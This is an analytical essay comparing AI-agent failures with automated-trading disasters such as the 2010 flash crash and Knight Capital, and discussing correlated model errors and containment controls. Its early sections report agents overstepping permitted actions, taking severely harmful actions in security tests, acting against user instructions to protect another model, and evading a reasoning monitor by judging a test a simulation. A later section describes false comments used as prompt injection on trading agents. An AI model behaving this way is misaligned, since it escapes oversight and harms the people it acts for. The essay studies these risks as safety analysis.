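The evidence on the first two questions favours alignment. The agents in Zhang and colleagues' study overstepped with tools they were supposed to have. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The figure was roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. On the third question, isolation looks sufficient for these tests, which didn't need the open internet.

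Both explanations can be true of the same incident, because an agent needs both a route to an outside system and a tendency to misuse it. Roughly,

$$P(\text{incident})=P(\text{route open})\times P(\text{harmful action}\mid\text{route open})$$

Suppose a laboratory runs 10,000 security tests and leaves a route open by mistake in 100 of them. A model that causes harm in 80% of those cases will produce 80 incidents. Replacing it with a model that causes harm in 30% of them cuts the number to 30. Keeping the old model but making the mistake ten times rarer cuts it to 8, and doing both cuts it to 3. In this example, better containment helps more than a better model, and it is also easier to check.

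The calculation treats the two factors as separate, but a skilled agent may be able to open a route that its developers had closed. The result is also different for agents doing ordinary work. An email agent must reach other people's inboxes to be useful, so the route is always open and the first factor is close to 1. A company can still narrow the agent's permissions, as it could have done for Yue's inbox, but safe use of the remaining access depends on the model's behaviour and on how well the company monitors it.

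Monitoring is still partly subject to the alignment problem. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Those that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour. But one that reads a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as a simulation. Monitors that judge agents by their actions are more like a refinery's trip sensor, which works independently of the optimiser's calculations.

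### Old mechanism, new kind of rule

The gap between a stated goal and the intended one is an old problem, and it explains much of what agents did in 2026. The models in Anthropic's incidents kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given, much as the boat kept collecting points. Anthropic says that the failures were of a known kind but that their severity changed its view.

The possible consequences of such a failure have changed more. The circling boat spoiled a game, whereas an agent with a browser can send a false statement to the police. The difference comes from the agent's access, and supporters of established engineering are right that companies can limit that access.

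Headlines overstate the evidence that agents knowingly defy explicit orders. Yue's agent had probably lost the order, the Philadelphia instructions did not mention forms, and the prompts in Anthropic's security tests did not state which systems were off limits. In another of Anthropic's cases, which is less ambiguous, Fortune reports that a model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission. The clearest examples come from simulations. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic distinguishes agents that comply with harmful requests from agents that act against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model. Researchers designed those simulations to find failures, so the results show that agents can behave this way but not how often they do.

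Even so, an agent can break a rule in a way that a script cannot. When a programmer writes into a script that payments over £10,000 need approval, the script can't make such a payment without approval unless it has a bug. When a manager types the same rule to an agent, the agent may overlook it, lose track of it or reason its way around it. Stating a rule in software used to enforce it too, but with general agents these are separate steps. This matters for any safeguard that consists only of an instruction, even if no agent ever defies one on purpose. The manager can restore the old protection by also setting the limit in the payment system, but this works only for rules that other software can check, such as a limit on an amount, and not for a rule that a witness statement must be true.

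## Whether failures happen faster and spread further

A limit in a payment system helps only if it takes effect before the money has gone, and software can spend money very fast. The best records of this come from financial markets, where automated trading went badly wrong in 2010 and 2012. Such failures can happen without a general agent, since the trading programs had narrow jobs and could do little except buy, sell or cancel an order.

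### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated together, and the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) collects their findings. Berman (2010), in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, gives an SEC adviser's account of the inquiry. The main events were:

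1. At 2:32 p.m. an investment firm began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, with no limit on price or time.
2. That morning there had been buy orders waiting for about 100,000 contracts. By 2:40 only 15,000 remained, and about four minutes later roughly 1,000. The price fell 5% in five minutes.
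3. At 2:45 the exchange's software stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds, and the price then began to recover.
4. Hundreds of individual shares and funds collapsed next, some to a penny or less, before they rebounded too.

The 9% rule could speed up the selling. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell 1,800 in the next. If short-term traders then doubled the volume by passing contracts back and forth, it would sell 3,600, even though nobody new wanted to own the contracts.

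The collapse in individual shares had a different cause. Trading firms told investigators that they had pulled back because prices were moving too fast, they were reaching their own risk limits, or they suspected faulty data. Each firm's pause was sensible, but together the pauses removed most of the buyers. Procter & Gamble's shares were down 23% at one point and 36% a minute later. Berman notes that nobody came forward at 23% with the $25 million or so that would have stopped the fall.

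Total losses are hard to state, because most prices recovered and the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at extreme prices. People also disagree about the cause. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the E-Mini's trading records, found that high-frequency traders behaved much as they had on the three previous days and did not cause the crash. The DESK's *CFTC & SEC* reports that the CFTC attributed the crash to one trader's manipulation. Manipulation may have added to the pressure on the E-Mini, but it doesn't explain why so many firms stopped buying shares.

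### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. One of its programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the program's failure to a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers.

The old function had a counter that stopped it from sending more small orders once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest the old function. In July 2012 it installed a new function and reused the switch that had once turned on the old one. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

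When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server ran the old function without its counter. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million, or over $10 million a minute.

Knight's staff had several chances to prevent or limit this. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the old function, but nobody had designed the emails as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff noticed the growing positions on a monitoring screen that lagged and didn't show the limits. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven correctly updated servers while the system was still trading, which made those servers run the old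 function as well.

The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but no software enforced it. If Knight's $6.65 billion of positions had built up there at an even rate, they would have passed the limit in less than a second. At that rate, even an enforced limit of $500 million would have stopped the trading in under four minutes.

### Controls on automated trading

The SEC adopted its Market Access Rule in November 2010, six months after the flash crash. It requires brokers to have controls that keep their total orders within preset credit and capital limits and catch orders that have the wrong price or size or look like duplicates. The rule already applied to Knight, which had checks earlier in the process but no adequate check at the last point before orders reached the market. According to the SEC (2013), Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement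 action under the rule.

Trading halts address the problem of firms pausing at different times. After the flash crash, American exchanges began a trial in which they all paused trading in a share if its price moved by 10% or more within five minutes. They later added price bands that prevent trades too far from a share's recent price.

Since 2018, European rules have required any firm that trades by algorithm to have a "kill" function that can immediately cancel all the firm's unexecuted orders at every trading venue. Knight, by contrast, had no clear procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system.

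These controls work because every order passes through a broker and a trading venue, either of which can refuse it. Orders also have a fixed form, so software can read the price and quantity without working out why a program sent the order. Until an order is matched with a buyer or seller, it stays on a list from which the firm can remove it. In these respects the controls resemble a refinery's shutdown system.

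### Normal accidents

In 1984 the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents even if people run them well. He classified systems by their interactions and their coupling. Interactions are *complex* when parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see. Coupling is *tight* when one step quickly leads to the next and there is little slack to stop or try something else.

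| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Simple interactions | Post office | Dam |
| Complex interactions | University | Nuclear power station |

In a complex system with tight coupling, small faults can combine before anyone understands them. Perrow called the resulting accident "normal" because it follows from the system's design, even if it is rare. He also saw a conflict between the remedies, since people on the spot need freedom to improvise when a system is complex, but tight coupling calls for central control and fixed procedures.

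Knight's failure fits both of Perrow's variables, complexity and coupling. A reused switch, a moved counter and a missed server were harmless separately, but together they did enormous damage before staff could find the cause. However, the SEC concluded that having a second person check the servers could have prevented it. Perrow could answer that some other combination would eventually have caused a failure at Knight, but even if true, that answer makes the theory hard to disprove. The theory is more useful as design advice. For example, a trading halt loosens the coupling without making the market less complex.

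The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies Perrow's term "normal accident" to the Hugging Face breach. It argues that society should expect such incidents and even welcome them, because people can learn from failures while they still do fairly little damage. It cites as precedent the Morris worm of 1988, a student's experiment that disabled about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet, within hours. The worm led to the first computer emergency response team, announced five weeks later with four part-time staff. Building an international network of such teams took until about 2005.

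The breach fits only one of Perrow's variables well. Its interactions were complex, since several agents found one another, built a shared memory and divided up the work, as Baronchelli describes in his August 2026 essay *AI*. But the coupling was loose compared with that of a trading floor, because OpenAI had about two months to stop its agents. Calling the breach a normal accident makes it sound less preventable than it was. The foundation's practical advice holds whether or not the label fits, because Hugging Face didn't know for weeks who had attacked it, and faster ways to share such information would help.

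### CrowdStrike and shared software

A failure can also spread widely because many organisations run the same program. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights, and hospitals and banks lost access to their systems. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many of the crashed machines by hand.

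No AI agent or attacker was involved. The usual protection is a staged release, in which a supplier sends an update to a few machines first and waits. AI suppliers can do the same by giving a new model to a small share of customers first. However, a crashed computer is obvious at once. If a new model made agents slightly too willing to accept changed bank details, the first customers might not notice for weeks, and the release would go ahead.

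### Models that make the same mistakes

General agents are slow compared with trading programs, and a long office task can take one nearly as long as Knight Capital's trading failure lasted. Agents could still do damage quickly if thousands of them made the same mistake at the same time. Many companies build their agents on the same few models, so this risk depends partly on how often those models fail on the same tasks.

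*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one set of 14,042 questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

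Having one model check another is common practice, but it is less reliable when both make the same mistakes. When Kim and colleagues used a model as a grader, it overrated less accurate models because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistakes.

They also simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If employers had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have received no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Part of that difference is reasonable, because good rankings should agree about unsuitable applicants, but an applicant whom the models all misjudge in the same way also gets no interviews.

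The cost of shared errors can be expressed as a number of independent opinions. If *N* forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between the errors of any two is *ρ*, they are worth

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model, which makes ten copies worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. A hundred copies would be worth only about 1.5. In the study's simulated prediction market, ten copies together were right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy working alone (70.2%).

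Buying models from different companies may not do much to prevent shared errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. At a correlation of 0.78, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The models were older, and some may have seen the answers to certain questions in training, so the exact figures are uncertain.

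*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that such measurements depend on what researchers assume independence would look like. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time. If their errors were independent across all questions, both would be right or both wrong on 68% of them. But if half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model gets 60% of the hard ones right, the models will match on 76% of all questions, even if their errors on the hard ones are independent.

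The objection is a sound reason not to blame shared training for all agreement between models. It matters less to a company that wants a second model to catch the first one's mistakes, because the check fails on hard cases whatever the reason. Comparing models with people would be more useful. If two clerks miss the same forged invoices as often as two models do, replacing the clerks with models adds no new risk of this kind.

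### When agreement moves a market

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tests how shared behaviour affects a simulated market. Traders bought and sold a single stock, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The researchers gradually replaced traders who acted at random with language models that received a signal of the true value. The more models took part, the closer the price stayed to the true value.

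The researchers then gave every model eight comments in every round, all claiming the signal was 25–30% too high. With only models trading, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. The share of orders that pushed the price towards the true value fell from 100% with neutral comments to between 42% and 68% with the false ones, depending on the model.

This was a harsh test, because every trader read the same false comments and no better-informed trader could profit by betting against the others. It still shows that agreement among traders can steady a market or upset it, depending on whether their shared information is true. The comments also contained instructions for the models on how to trade, so they are a form of prompt injection that works on many agents at once.

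The title's claim about better models has weaker support. In a separate experiment with seven models, Ross and colleagues found that pairs of more capable models behaved more alike, even after accounting for how they responded to mispricing. But all 21 pairs came from those seven models, so they overlap heavily and the result is less certain than its statistics suggest.

### Agents that respond to one another

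Agents can also cause trouble by reacting to each other. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, argue that agents that are each aligned may not be aligned as a group. They imagine 100 fishing boats hearing a warning about whales, where 90 turn back and the other 10 return with all the fish. If agents compete in this way, those that respect a limit may lose business to those that don't. Bariach and Law want as much investment in the rules and incentives that shape how agents interact as in the agents themselves.

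The boats are a thought experiment, but *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) collects some real cases and measurements. In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs kept repricing a biology textbook in response to each other until it cost $23,698,655.93 plus shipping. If one program sets its price 1% below its rival's and the rival sets its own 27% above, each round raises prices by about 26%, and a $100 book passes $23 million in 54 rounds. Neither rule is absurd alone, and a person who saw either price could have stopped the increases.

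Other effects are harder to spot. Baronchelli cites simulations in which pricing algorithms, including agents built on language models, kept prices above the competitive level without communicating. In his own group's experiment, agents earned a reward for choosing the same name as a partner. The population came to strongly prefer one name even when no agent showed that preference on its own, so testing the agents separately would have missed it. A trading halt wouldn't catch such failures either, because nothing moves suddenly.

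Where agents work in a team, the pattern of connections affects how an error spreads. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models this like an infection, with an approximate risk score of

$$R\approx\frac{\beta\,\rho(A)}{\delta}$$

Here *β* is the rate at which an agent picks up an error from another, *δ* is the rate at which agents drop errors, and *ρ*(*A*) measures how connected the group is. An error tends to grow at first if *R* is above 1. Suppose *β* is 0.05 and *δ* is 0.2. If ten agents all read one another's messages, *ρ*(*A*) is 9 and *R* is 2.25, so the error spreads. If each agent reads only the messages of its two neighbours in a ring, *ρ*(*A*) is 2 and *R* is 0.5, so the error dies out. In the study's tests, errors also spread quickly through groups with a central hub. A company can choose these connections for its own agents but not for agents that meet on the open web.

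### Email, the web and cloud services

Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by who governs the agents. One organisation may control all of them, several organisations may share an environment with agreed rules, or agents may meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. A stock exchange is an example of the second setting, and its controls depend on its participants sharing agreed rules.

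| Trading control | What it relies on | For agents using email, the web and cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Limit checked before each order | One checkpoint that sees every order and its size | Works for payments through one bank; harder for emails, whose harm has no obvious size |
| Halt for all traders | A venue that can stop everyone | Each service can block agents it recognises, but none can pause all of them |
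| Cancel all orders | A list of orders not yet carried out | A company can cancel logins and queued actions, but not emails that people have read |
| Reconstruction afterwards | Records that investigators can combine | Records are spread across many companies |

Individual services already have some of these controls. Email providers cap the number of messages an account can send, and cloud companies limit how much computing a customer can use. But each cap covers only one service, so an agent with a £20,000 cap at each of five payment services can spend £100,000. The Market Access Rule requires the broker to count a customer's orders together. A company could similarly apply one limit across all its agents by sending their actions through a single gateway, provided the agents can't bypass it.

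A gateway doesn't help when the trouble comes from many companies at once. Suppose 10,000 companies' agents read the same false report that a supplier is bankrupt, and each cancels one order. Every cancellation is within its company's limits, and each gateway handles only one. The supplier may then really go bankrupt. Agents make a substantive difference to trading controls here, because no single venue handles all the cancellations.

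Investigating such a case would also be slow. After the flash crash, the CFTC needed only a few weeks to collect its data on the E-Mini, which trades on one market. The SEC needed a dedicated team and about three months for shares, because each exchange kept its records differently. It took that long even though the exchanges were regulated and cooperative and the orders had a standard form. Berman supported a shared audit trail for all share trading, and agents would need a similar one covering many more kinds of action.

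The company that supplies the model may be the closest equivalent to a trading venue. When the model runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier could detect the same unusual action across thousands of customers and pause it. But it sees only its own models, often can't see the results of their actions, and can't monitor or pause models that people run on their own machines. A general pause could also do harm, as the trading firms' pauses did in 2010. If companies rely on agents to pay invoices and answer customers, all that work would stop at once. A narrower pause, for instance on changes to bank details, would do less damage, but only if the supplier could identify those requests reliably.
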